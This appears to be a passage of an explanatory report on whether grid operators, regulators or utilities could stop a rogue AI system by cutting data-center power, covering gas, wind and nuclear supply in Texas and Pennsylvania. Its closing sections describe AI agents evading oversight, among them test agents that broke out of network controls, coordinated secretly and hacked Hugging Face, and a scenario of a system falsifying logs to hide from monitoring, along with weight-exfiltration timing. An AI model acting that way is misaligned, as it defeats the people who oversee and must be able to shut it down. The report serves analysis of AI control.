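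An owner could prepare for this by storing fuel, but would need a lot of it. Liquefied gas takes up about one six-hundredth of its normal volume, yet one day's supply for the 500 MW plant would still require 1.3 million gallons of storage in very cold tanks. Resupplying it by road would take around 130 truckloads a day. Some turbines can switch to diesel, and at 70 gallons per megawatt-hour the plant would burn 840,000 gallons a day. Fuel cells and most gas piston engines can't switch. Owners may also see less need for diesel generators, since Thomas notes that onsite gas plants can take over their role once a site connects to the grid. A data center that leaves out the generators to save money has no stored fuel.

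Several parties can lawfully stop the gas:

- The pipeline company can do so on the terms of its contract or tariff, for example if the customer doesn't pay, or if it bought interruptible service and firm customers need the capacity.
- State regulators can decide which customers lose gas first in a shortage. In Texas that is the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas despite its name.
- The federal pipeline safety agency can order a company to shut down a hazardous line.
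- A court can order a stop in a case before it.

ERCOT and PJM are not on the list, and none of these grounds concerns what a data center is computing. If a pipeline company cut off a paying customer with firm service because an official asked it to, the company could expect a lawsuit.

Refusing a new pipeline is easier than closing one already in use. Thomas reports that New Mexico blocked a planned gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a Stargate site that was to run on 2.45 GW of fuel cells. His satellite images suggest that the project will miss its 2027 target as a result.

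The grid can also affect an islanded site through its fuel supply. Some of the compressors that push gas through pipelines run on grid electricity, so a blackout that stopped them could cut off fuel to a gas plant that has no connection to the grid.

### Air permits

A large gas plant normally needs an air permit before construction, which gives environmental regulators a say over the data center's power. In New Jersey, Nebius has struggled to get a permit for a 400 MW onsite plant at Vineland, and seven of the nine batches of computing that it owes Microsoft depend on that plant. In Texas, Governor Abbott halted environmental permits for data centers in September.

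The Southaven dispute is a better test of whether permits can stop a plant that is already running. Between August and December 2025, xAI installed turbines there without air permits. Mississippi's environmental agency had accepted that the turbines were "mobile" and "temporary" because they stayed on flatbed trailers. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026. Its complaint lists at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW. Among other things, the NAACP wants the court to make xAI stop running the unpermitted turbines, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a case page by Earthjustice, one of the law firms representing the NAACP.

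On October 30 Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case and held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). She had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction. The state agency replied that the ruling does not bind it, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. The U.S. Justice Department has sided with xAI, arguing that such suits can threaten national security, and on November 30 it asked for permission to appeal, according to Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026).

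Sixteen months after the first turbines arrived, no court had ordered xAI to turn any of them off. Legal pressure may have had some effect at Colossus 1, where xAI removed 20 of as many as 35 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15. But this took months, and regulators and judges in such cases look at emissions, so they would have no grounds to act against a clean plant with a valid permit.

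Fines seem even less likely to stop a data center. In a separate matter, Mississippi can charge $25,000 a day for each water-permit violation at Southaven. A 300 MW data center earns about $9.5 million a day at the Vineland price.

The new TVA connection lets Colossus 2 draw on the grid as well as its temporary turbines, so anyone who wanted to stop all the computers would have to cut off both. If a court stopped the turbines, the site could still draw on the grid, which Musk says can supply almost a gigawatt, and it could still use the turbines if TVA opened its breaker.

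### Parts and staff

Gas plants need constant maintenance, and the damage that Malik described makes them more dependent on spare parts. Stargate's Frontier site in Texas will have 620 engines. If the manufacturer stopped supplying parts and technicians to a plant like this, the engines would fail one after another and the plant would shut down over months. Owners can guard against this by stockpiling parts or making their own. SpaceX has started to manufacture turbine blades, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026), although its stated purpose was to get generators for its data centers faster.

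The plant's own staff can trip a gas turbine or engine in seconds and close its fuel valves. An order to shut down would therefore work faster than action against the plant's permits or supply of parts, if the staff obeyed it. But a grid operator has no authority to give that order at a site that isn't on its grid.

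## What changes when a data center sits beside a nuclear plant or wind farm?

Unlike an onsite gas plant, a nuclear plant or wind farm next door usually can't keep a data center running after the utility disconnects it, because neither works well without the grid. In Texas, if the plant was there first, ERCOT can have the plant send all its power to the public during a shortage, so the data center loses the plant's supply along with the grid's.

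### How Texas reviews a data center at an existing plant

A data center that connects behind a power plant's meter usually has a "net-metering arrangement" with the plant. The meter at their shared grid connection records only the difference between what the plant generates and what the data center uses. If a 1,000 MW plant supplies 700 MW to the data center, the public grid receives the other 300 MW. According to ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026), Texas legislators worried that these arrangements would divert power the public already relied on.

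Section 39.169 of the Utilities Code, another part of SB 6, requires a review before an operating plant can pair with a new load above the 75 MW threshold. It applies to plants registered with ERCOT as stand-alone generation as of September 1, 2025. The plant's owner must notify ERCOT before the arrangement begins.

1. ERCOT studies how the new load and the loss of generation would affect the grid. It has 120 days from the date it receives all the information it requires.
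2. The PUCT then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, deny it or impose reasonable conditions.
3. If the PUCT misses that deadline, the arrangement counts as approved, apparently with no conditions at all.

The local utility can object for reasonable cause until the PUCT decides. Only the PUCT, ERCOT, that utility, and the companies in the arrangement can be parties to the case, so neighbors and consumer groups can't join.

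One mandatory condition applies to plants that offered the grid "dispatchable" capacity, meaning power the operator can turn up or down on command. After a data center connects, the plant must still be able to offer at least as much when ERCOT asks for it ahead of an expected emergency. For example, in May 2026 the PUCT approved a 760 MW data center beside a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County. When both run at full capacity, the grid normally receives 339 MW. If ERCOT instructs it to, the plant must send all 1,099 MW to the grid within 30 minutes, and the data center must reduce its use or switch to backup generation.

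The PUCT can add other conditions, such as making the companies pay for transmission lines that the arrangement leaves underused. Latitude Media's *How a Crusoe Google campus became Texas co-location test case* reports that the PUCT's rules count a line as underused if it is expected to carry at least 25 percent less power. The PUCT must review the conditions at least every five years unless they have an end date.

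The statute has two exemptions. One is for plants whose original registration included a co-located large load, even if that load started up later. The other is for plants in which the data center customer's parent company held a majority interest on January 1, 2025. A company that bought its plant in 2024 can therefore connect its own data center without this review.

Section 39.169 also excludes plants registered after September 1, 2025, including most of the gas plants that developers are now building for data centers. The legislature had good reason to exclude them, since a new plant doesn't reduce the public's existing power supply. But the exclusion means ERCOT can't use this section to claim their output in an emergency.

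### Two data centers and one wind farm

The Goodnight wind farm in Armstrong County, in the Texas Panhandle, can generate up to 265.5 MW. Crusoe and Google are developing a data center campus next to it. On April 23, 2026, the PUCT voted 5 to 0 to let a 265 MW data center there connect behind the wind farm's meter (Webb, 2026, *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*). In January, Crusoe and the wind farm's owner had applied to add a second data center, of 260 MW, behind the same meter. In March, while that application was pending, Crusoe transferred the co-located part of the campus to Ensign Infrastructure, which appears to be a company set up for this purpose.

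The PUCT approved the second data center in an order of July 23, according to Utility Dive. (The law firm White & Case dates the order July 24.) The main conditions are:

- In a grid emergency, the data center must be able to curtail its full load within 30 minutes of ERCOT's instruction, with a breaker disconnecting it if necessary.
- ERCOT must give at least 60 minutes' notice "when practicable".
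- The wind farm must make all its available output accessible to the grid.
- The data center gets no pay for these reductions and can't join any of the paid demand-reduction programs run by ERCOT or the utilities.
- Later owners inherit the conditions, and the companies must apply for a review three to five years after the order.

Ensign, Crusoe and the wind farm's owner objected that the two data centers would together have to curtail about 525 MW because of a 265.5 MW wind farm. They argued that section 39.169 lets the PUCT offset only the generation that an arrangement removes from the grid, and that curtailing the first data center already did that.

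White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) explains why this argument failed. Suppose the wind farm is producing 200 MW when an emergency begins. The first data center shuts down, but the second keeps drawing 260 MW. It takes all 200 MW of the wind power behind the meter and another 60 MW from the grid, so none of the wind farm's output reaches the public. The PUCT held that the condition was meant to make the existing plant fully available, and that this requires both data centers to curtail.

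The PUCT is right about where the power goes, but this doesn't fully answer the companies' objection. If the second data center were a mile away with its own grid connection, it would still use 260 MW and the region would be just as short of power. ERCOT's argument about incentives is more persuasive. If a site had to curtail only as much as its plant could generate, a developer could put a 1,000 MW data center behind a 50 MW plant, and ERCOT couldn't curtail the other 950 MW under these conditions. The PUCT also considered the burden voluntary, since developers accept it in exchange for a faster connection.

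In its first application, Crusoe also argued that wind farms should be exempt because they aren't dispatchable. The statute partly supports this, since the mandatory return applies only to dispatchable capacity. But it separately allows the PUCT to require a plant to provide capacity, and a customer to reduce load, "during certain events". These optional conditions aren't expressly limited to dispatchable capacity, so they probably give the PUCT enough authority over a wind farm.

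Crusoe also objected that 30 minutes is too short, saying an AI data center needs at least an hour to avoid hardware failures and permanent loss of work. The PUCT answered that ERCOT's needs override concerns about particular hardware, though it added the 60-minute notice. The claim about lost work seems doubtful because AI training software regularly saves its progress. The hardware concern is more plausible, especially if the cooling stops before the servers do.

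### Does the order stop the computers?

The order stops the data center from using the grid and the wind farm, but its computers can keep running if they have another source of power. White & Case describes the duty as full disconnection from the ERCOT system, while ERCOT describes the conditions in the two earlier approvals as a choice between reducing use and switching to backup generation.

Interconnection.fyi's *Amazon Goes Nuclear in ERCOT, Virginia Weighs Overhaul to Transmission Funding* (2026), a newsletter written before the July order, predicted that full backup power would become "an absolute necessity" for co-located sites in Texas because a data center must curtail its whole load, however small the plant beside it. A 1,000 MW data center beside a 50 MW plant would therefore need about 1,000 MW of backup, rather than 50 MW, to keep running at full load.

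"Necessity" is too strong a word to apply to every site, because the owner of an AI training site may choose to let the computers stop. Interconnection.fyi infers from Crusoe's testimony about hardware damage that Crusoe's two data centers don't have full backup ready to use. If so, an ERCOT instruction would stop at least part of their computing. Crusoe is building 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines elsewhere on the campus, which could keep the computers running if Crusoe connected them to the two data centers.

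The wind farm would be little help in a grid disconnection. Most wind turbines follow the voltage and frequency set by the grid and shut down without it. Even with batteries that could set both, the wind farm would not produce enough power. A wind farm in a windy area might average 45 percent of its capacity over a year. At Goodnight that would be about 119 MW, less than a quarter of what the two data centers need, and on a calm evening output could be close to zero. The data centers therefore rely on the grid for most of their power, as ordinary customers do.

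ERCOT can use the co-location conditions earlier in a shortage than its other powers to cut customers' electricity without their consent. ERCOT (2025) told its board that it would recommend curtailing co-located loads before other firm loads. Its control room first tells them to get ready, then issues an instruction that starts the 30-minute countdown, and finally tells them when normal operations can resume. ERCOT says these steps may let it avoid an emergency, so a data center beside an existing plant could have to leave the grid when no other large customer does.

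Ensign called this "a massive, free ancillary service", meaning that ERCOT gets free help of a kind it normally buys. White & Case suggests that the prospect of 30-minute shutdowns might push some developers toward long-duration batteries or sites fully disconnected from the grid. Either would reduce ERCOT's ability to shut down their computers.

### Amazon's plan for Comanche Peak

Amazon and the power company Vistra want to use the same process at a much larger plant. Comanche Peak, southwest of Fort Worth, has two reactors with a combined capacity of 2,400 MW. They plan to put a data center of up to 1,200 MW behind its meter. *Vistra supports Texas data center pause, execs say* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that Vistra's contract to supply Amazon runs for 20 years, with deliveries starting in 2027. Energy Central's *Vistra announces Comanche deal, plan to add 860 MW of natural gas* reports that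 deliveries will reach the full 1,200 MW by 2032 and that the reactors are licensed through 2053.

Crusoe opposed the 30-minute condition, but Amazon and Vistra offered it in their application. They would make all of Comanche Peak's capacity available to ERCOT within 30 minutes of an instruction. Amazon can make this offer because it plans to install backup generators that can power the entire data center. In an emergency, the reactors would keep running at full power, the 1,200 MW that normally goes to Amazon would go to the public, and the servers would run on the generators.

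This backup would be unusually large. With generators of 2.5 MW each, Amazon would need 480 of them, not counting spares. If they all ran at full load and burned 70 gallons of diesel per megawatt-hour, they would use 84,000 gallons an hour, or about four million gallons in two days.

The data center could also need its backup generators outside grid emergencies. Amazon says in its application that it doesn't expect the data center ever to draw power from the grid. One reactor can supply up to about 1,200 MW while the other refuels, but if both were out at once, the data center would have to run on its generators or reduce its load.

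ERCOT and the PUCT's staff have recommended approving the arrangement with a 30-minute emergency cutoff, and the PUCT has until December 12, 2026 to decide, according to Energy News Beat's *Amazon Wants Half of a Texas Nuclear Plant Behind the Meter*. The arrangement would reduce ERCOT's reserve margin, its spare generating capacity above expected peak demand, by less than one percentage point. Some local comments on the case still cite an earlier figure of 2.54 points, which has been corrected. There is no official estimate of the plan's effect on household bills.

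If the PUCT approves these terms, ERCOT will be able to get 1,200 MW back for the public unusually quickly, but it will have almost no power to stop the computing as long as the generators start and have fuel.

### Susquehanna's move onto the grid

Amazon had tried a similar plan at Pennsylvania's Susquehanna nuclear plant, which has two reactors and a capacity of about 2,500 MW. In March 2024, the plant's main owner, Talen Energy, announced that it had sold Amazon the neighboring data center campus for $650 million. The campus was to draw power directly from the plant. The existing connection agreement allowed up to 300 MW of load behind the meter, and PJM asked FERC to approve an amendment raising that limit to 480 MW. Amazon planned to use 960 MW eventually.

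Two large utilities, Exelon and American Electric Power, objected that the data center would still benefit from the grid and should pay for it like any other customer. They estimated that the plan could shift up to $140 million a year in costs to others. Talen disputed this and argued that a data center that took no power from the grid shouldn't pay to use it.

FERC rejected the amended agreement on November 1, 2024, by 2 votes to 1. The majority found that PJM hadn't shown why this site needed terms that differed from its standard agreement. The order did not ban data centers from connecting directly to nuclear plants. The dissenter, then-chairman Willie Phillips, called it a step backward for electric reliability and national security.

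In June 2025 Talen and Amazon announced a different arrangement, in which Talen would sell Amazon up to 1,920 MW through 2042 and the local utility, PPL Electric, would deliver it over its transmission lines. They planned to move the existing data center to this arrangement in spring 2026. The contract covers twice as much power as Amazon had planned to take behind the meter, but the power has to pass through equipment that a utility controls.

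### A contract for nuclear power is not a wire to a reactor

News reports often call a data center "nuclear-powered" when its owner has only signed a contract with a nuclear plant. The plant puts power into the grid, the data center takes power out, and the contract determines who pays whom. Electricity on the grid doesn't travel from a particular seller to a particular buyer, and the two can be hundreds of miles apart. Microsoft's agreement for the output of a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island and Meta's agreement with the Clinton plant in Illinois are both contracts of this kind.

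The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to cut the power.

| Event | Reactor feeds the data center directly | Nuclear power delivered over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| The utility disconnects the data center from the grid | The reactor may still supply it, unless someone also opens the direct connection | The data center loses all outside power |
| The reactor shuts down | The data center needs another reactor, the grid or its own backup | Other plants on the grid supply the power |
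| The power plant loses its own grid connection | The reactor will probably shut down too, leaving the data center on backup | Other plants on the grid supply the power |

If a data center beside a nuclear plant has a grid contract, the utility can still disconnect it by opening a breaker. This is now the intended arrangement at Susquehanna, where PPL can disconnect the data center while both reactors keep running.

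When a nuclear plant feeds a data center directly, opening a breaker on the line between them cuts off the servers and leaves the reactors connected to the grid. Opening the breakers between the plant and the grid is a much worse choice, because the reactors need that connection for safety.

### Why a large reactor needs the grid

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. Just after shutdown, this heat is about 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's normal heat output. Each reactor at Comanche Peak produces roughly 3,600 MW of heat to make 1,200 MW of electricity, so it would still produce more than 200 MW of heat at that point. In today's large US reactors, pumps have to carry this heat away, and most of those pumps need electricity.

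The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, requires each plant to have two independent connections from the transmission grid to its safety systems, as well as its own emergency diesel generators. Under typical license terms, a plant that loses one connection has about three days to restore it before it must begin shutting down, and a plant that loses both has about one day. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011 after an earthquake cut off grid power and a tsunami disabled most of the emergency generators.

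Under these rules, a large reactor can't lawfully run for long as the islanded power source for a data center. It would usually trip (shut down automatically) before the deadline anyway, because a plant that suddenly loses its grid connection has nowhere to send most of its output. If Comanche Peak were sending 1,200 MW to Amazon and 1,200 MW to the grid when it lost its grid connection, it would have to cut its output by half almost at once.

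During the blackout of August 14, 2003 in the northeastern United States and Canada, nine US reactors shut down. In Ontario, four reactors disconnected from the grid but kept running at low power, ready to help restart it. A large reactor can therefore keep running when it loses the grid if it is designed to, but US plants generally aren't.

Reactors also respond slowly when demand changes. French reactors, which adjust their output far more often than American ones, can change it by up to about 5 percent of their capacity per minute. For a 1,200 MW reactor, this is 60 MW a minute. If an AI training run suddenly needed another 300 MW, an islanded reactor would take five minutes to catch up:

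300 MW ÷ 60 MW per minute = 5 minutes

Batteries could cover the gap. The shortfall would shrink steadily from 300 MW to zero over five minutes, so the batteries would need to supply only 12.5 MWh, although they would have to be able to deliver 300 MW at the start. The plant can also handle a sudden fall in demand, up to a point, by sending surplus steam to its condenser instead of its turbine. Money could probably solve the problem of the plant's slow response. Its need for outside power is harder to remove, because that would mean changing its safety systems and its license.

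### What the NRC can shut down

The NRC can order a reactor to shut down by suspending, changing or revoking its license. The owner normally has a right to a hearing first, but the NRC can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the owner broke the rules willfully. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

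Once the staff carry out such an order, control rods drop into the reactor within a few seconds, and the turbine stops producing power soon afterward. But the NRC's authority covers the nuclear plant, not the data center's diesel generators. At Comanche Peak, an order to shut down both reactors would move Amazon's servers onto backup power and take up to 1,200 MW away from everyone else in Texas. Servers at a site with a grid contract would be unaffected.

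The NRC also needs a reason connected to its job, which is to protect the public from nuclear hazards and to protect the "common defense and security" in the use of nuclear materials. An AI system that attacked the plant's controls could well give it one. If the system caused harm elsewhere while the reactors ran safely, the NRC would find it much harder to justify acting on those grounds. The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC suspend licenses more broadly for the common defense and security, but only after Congress declares a war or national emergency.

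### Small reactors built to run alone

Some companies are designing small reactors that could supply a site without the grid. Each of NuScale Power's 77 MW modules sits in a large pool of water that absorbs decay heat without pumps if the power fails, so the reactor doesn't need the outside power connections that the NRC requires for large plants. NuScale says a plant with several modules could start up and run without a grid connection.

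The NRC approved NuScale's 77 MW design in May 2025, but a design approval doesn't permit anyone to build at a particular site. NuScale's most advanced US project, a six-module plant in Idaho, had ended in November 2023 after its expected costs rose and too few utilities signed up for the power. X-energy, another developer, applied in March 2025 for a permit to build four 80 MW reactors with the chemical company Dow in Seadrift, Texas. The reactors would supply a chemical plant rather than a data center, and X-energy didn't expect them to run until the early 2030s.

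Russia has shown that small reactors can supply an isolated network. Since 2020, a floating plant with two 35 MW reactors has powered the Arctic town of Pevek, which has no link to Russia's main grid. However, a town's demand is steadier than that of an AI training run, and 70 MW would supply only a small part of a gigawatt campus.

If companies build small reactors for data centers, outsiders will find them harder to shut down than gas plants. A gas plant shuts down soon after its pipeline closes, but a small reactor can typically run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it. Officials who wanted to shut one down would have to rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the plant's staff.

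## When would cutting power stop an AI system?

Cutting power stops an AI system if officials have found the computers it runs on, no copy runs elsewhere, and both grid and onsite power go off before the system can move. These conditions are easiest to meet at a large site that trains new models. A finished model can run on much less equipment and in many more places, so a power cut is much less likely to stop it.

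### Power as the last of six steps

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) is a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could currently stop an out-of-control AI system both quickly and lawfully by cutting its electricity.

The paper is about "loss of control". It uses the research organization RAND's definition, in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This excludes misuse and ordinary malfunctions, because in those cases officials can order an owner to act. The paper sets out six responses, from the mildest to the most drastic.

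| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the activity | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Voluntarily disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that no human knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on computers the developer doesn't control |
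| Shut down the facility | The data center operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

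Cutting power comes last because it is the most disruptive and least precise response. It matters only if the earlier steps fail. They could fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer, or because people don't agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

If each of these four failures had an independent one-in-ten chance, all four would occur together in only one emergency in 10,000. Colgan and colleagues point out that the failures aren't independent, because a capable system could cause them by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. Such a system might also interfere with the last step by attacking the computers that utilities use to open many breakers remotely.

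### The scenario of the leased servers

The white paper's main example is a moderately dangerous system. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a multi-tenant data center. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing account and collects payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't step in because the license gives it no control over the adapted system or the hardware.

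The example involves a moderate danger because officials might disregard the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. This makes the example more useful, but it also puts the system in a multi-tenant data center, where a grid disconnection would probably work badly. These data centers sell reliable power to many customers, possibly including hospitals or payment companies, so they have a strong reason to install full backup.

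The building's operator could switch off the racks running the system without affecting anyone else. This fits the paper's conclusion that if private firms don't act voluntarily, the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown, and grid disconnection is "at best a weak backstop". Its reasons include the difficulty of locating the system, onsite backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty.

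### How OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026

An incident in July 2026 shows how the earlier steps can work. It involved AI agents, which are models combined with software that lets them take actions, such as running programs or using accounts. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, with some safeguards turned off. The agents bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to find material that would help them pass the test. Roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*.

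Hugging Face got the agents out of its systems first, by closing the flaw they had used, rebuilding the affected machines and revoking the stolen credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When it published the disclosure on July 16, it didn't know whose agents they were or which model they used. It had ended the break-in without finding the agents' computers or turning them off.

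OpenAI then stopped the agents themselves. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| June 27 | Traced suspicious activity to the agents' message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 to 7 | Took a compromised server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and then resumed the tests |
| July 19 | Received an alert at 12:03 UTC and began stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
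| July 20 | Deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, cut the test machines' outbound network access and found the link to Hugging Face |
| July 23 | Reported that all work using this family of research models had stopped, and locked down the models' files |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and use of the main model involved |
| July 29 | Shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed |

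OpenAI doesn't mention cutting power in its account of its response. A power cut could have hindered that response, because staff were using the same systems to preserve evidence and rebuild what the agents had damaged. Cutting power to a whole building might also have stopped unrelated work, whereas OpenAI says its customers' products remained available throughout.

OpenAI had the means to stop the agents in June but didn't recognize the danger. Staff who thought the test could safely continue wouldn't have asked a utility to cut the power, so better ways to shut the agents down, electrical or otherwise, would have made little difference until someone decided to use them.

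The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that OpenAI lost control of a big part of its own computing infrastructure to the agents. OpenAI's timeline partly supports him. On July 19 the agents gained administrator powers over a cluster of machines and obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, but the staff kept enough control to start stopping the runs that afternoon. If a more capable system had locked them out, they would have needed a way to stop it that didn't depend on the same software, such as physically cutting the power.

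The July case also doesn't show what a company would do if a shutdown cost it a lot of money. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off their sources of revenue. The model OpenAI shut down was an internal prototype it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part in the attack, and OpenAI doesn't report withdrawing it from sale. There were reasons to treat the two differently, since Sol played a smaller role and the version on sale had safeguards that the test version lacked, but shutting down the prototype also cost OpenAI less than withdrawing Sol would have.

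### Finding the computers

In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, lists three requirements for a shutdown. Someone has to trace the harmful act to a rogue agent, find the hardware and whoever is responsible for it, and have a way to force the hardware off. A grid operator's ability to cut electricity helps only with the third requirement.

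In the July incident, the first two took about a week. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events from the attack, but the agents had sent their commands through public services and many short-lived test environments. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out the connection on July 20 by comparing the stolen credentials each had found. Until then, no official could have said which data center to disconnect, even though the agents' owner was cooperating and investigating its own systems.

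Even the right data center may contain only part of the AI system. The model does the reasoning, and software called a harness connects it to accounts and tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run almost anywhere. If it loses its connection to OpenAI's model, it can switch to one from Anthropic, Google or a Chinese company. On this view, disconnecting a data center removes only one of several model suppliers the harness can use.

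Each supplier can close the agent's account, and a replacement model may be too weak to continue the work, so Nguyen's conclusion that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop seems too strong. Stopping one model matters a great deal if the danger comes from its unusual abilities, even if the harness keeps running. But if any good model could do the work, a power cut at one company's site achieves little.

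Michael Vermeer of RAND says in the same article that a cutoff at a single building could be "trivially easy". That is true for someone who is in the building and knows which machines to unplug, but a utility is not on site and does not know which machines those are.

### Copies that run somewhere else

A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model, so a power cut at one site does not affect copies elsewhere.

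Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Hugging Face used one of these open-weight models, GLM-5.2, on its own infrastructure to investigate the July attack. Cutting power could not stop every copy of a model like this, because its developer doesn't know where all the copies are.

Most leading US companies keep the weights of their best models secret, but a copy can leave quickly if the protections fail:

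time to copy = size of the weights ÷ speed of the connection

If the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, a connection of 10 billion bits per second can carry them out in a little over 13 minutes. Developers can make this much harder by limiting outgoing traffic and watching for large transfers. The stolen copy would also have to run on powerful machines that someone has paid for or left unguarded.

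No AI system is known to have done all this. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, calls full escape hypothetical and distinguishes it from breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment, both of which have happened. In July the agents' actions reached Hugging Face, but the models apparently stayed on computers that OpenAI controlled. Cutting all power to those computers would therefore have stopped the models. The scripts they had left on Hugging Face's servers would have received no new commands from them.

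Even the developer can have difficulty establishing that no other copy is running. OpenAI had full access to its own systems and a large team working on the problem, but it still found another running version six days after reporting that everything in the model family was off. Officials who disconnected a site because the developer assured them it held the only copy would similarly risk leaving another copy running elsewhere.

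### Onsite power and the race against time

A grid disconnection leaves batteries, diesel generators and gas plants free to run, often for days and sometimes indefinitely. The cutoff works in time only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time until the computers lose power < time the system needs to move

Suppose a dangerous AI system needs 24 hours to copy its weights out, find other machines and start again. Monitoring catches it after one hour, officials take three more to agree on a cutoff, and the utility opens the breaker at once. The cutoff succeeds if the site has no backup power, because the computers stop after four hours. If the site has 48 hours of diesel, they keep running until hour 52, which is 28 hours after the system could have restarted elsewhere.

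These assumptions about the people involved are optimistic. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on July 8, eleven days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. Once they could run commands on a single Hugging Face server, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several clusters. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

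The notice that grid operators give before a curtailment would make cutting power less likely to stop an AI system. Thirty minutes' notice lets an ordinary customer save its work and shut down safely, but it would also give a system that can read its operator's messages time to copy itself to computers elsewhere.

Cutting the site's network connections first would avoid much of the problem. A system with diesel but no network can keep calculating, but it can't attack anyone outside the building or send its weights elsewhere, so officials can take the time they need to stop the generators. However, a large data center may have connections from many carriers, and officials would have to cut all of them. If they do, they have already contained the system, and cutting the power is an added safeguard.

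### Training a model and running one

Training, the process that creates a model, takes tens of thousands of chips or more, all working on one calculation. The chips constantly exchange results, so developers put them close together. Running at full capacity for a year, xAI's Colossus would use as much electricity as 200,000 American homes, according to a magazine article in the AI Incident Database. A site that large is hard to hide or replace.

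Running a finished model takes far less power than training one. Suppose one copy needs 20 kilowatts, including cooling. That is the peak demand of five homes by ERCOT's measure. One copy can also serve many agents at once. Colgan and colleagues argue more generally that the sites able to run a system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those able to produce it.

Partial curtailment therefore affects training a model and running one very differently. The table shows a 100 MW site that is either training a model with 30 days of work left or running copies of a finished one. Training speed is assumed to be proportional to power.

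| Power left at the site | Time to finish training | Copies of the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 30 days | 5,000 |
| 50 MW | 60 days | 2,500 |
| 10 MW | 300 days | 500 |
| None | Stops until power returns | None at this site |

A 90 percent cut would delay the training run by nine months, which might be long enough for a government to investigate or write new rules. The same cut would leave 500 copies of the finished model running. Having only 500 copies would hurt a company with millions of paying users, but it might not hinder a dangerous agent, which may need only a few.

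In a partial power cut, the data center's operator chooses which machines stay on. An operator willing to turn off the dangerous program can usually do so without a power cut. If the operator is unwilling or has been deceived, the program may be among the last to lose power.

The developer can resume a stopped training run from its last save, or move the saved files to another site. Stopping the run also does not affect models the developer has already finished.

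A model can also do damage before its training is finished, because developers now train agents partly by having them attempt tasks with real software tools. OpenAI's agents first left messages for each other during training runs in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Cutting power to a training site could therefore interrupt a dangerous agent as well as delay the next model.

### Why software and network controls usually come first

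Software and network controls are faster than a power cut and affect far fewer bystanders, provided people can still use them. OpenAI began stopping the relevant runs about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert. In a separate case on July 28, the UK's AI Security Institute ended runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers from agents it was testing, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*.

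These controls can also be selective. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert suggests in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* that companies give each agent workload its own identity and use it to limit what the workload can reach. If an agent misbehaves, the company can revoke its identity and leave everything else running. A breaker can't be used to shut off just one program in a building, so cutting power to stop an AI agent could also take a hospital's patient records offline.

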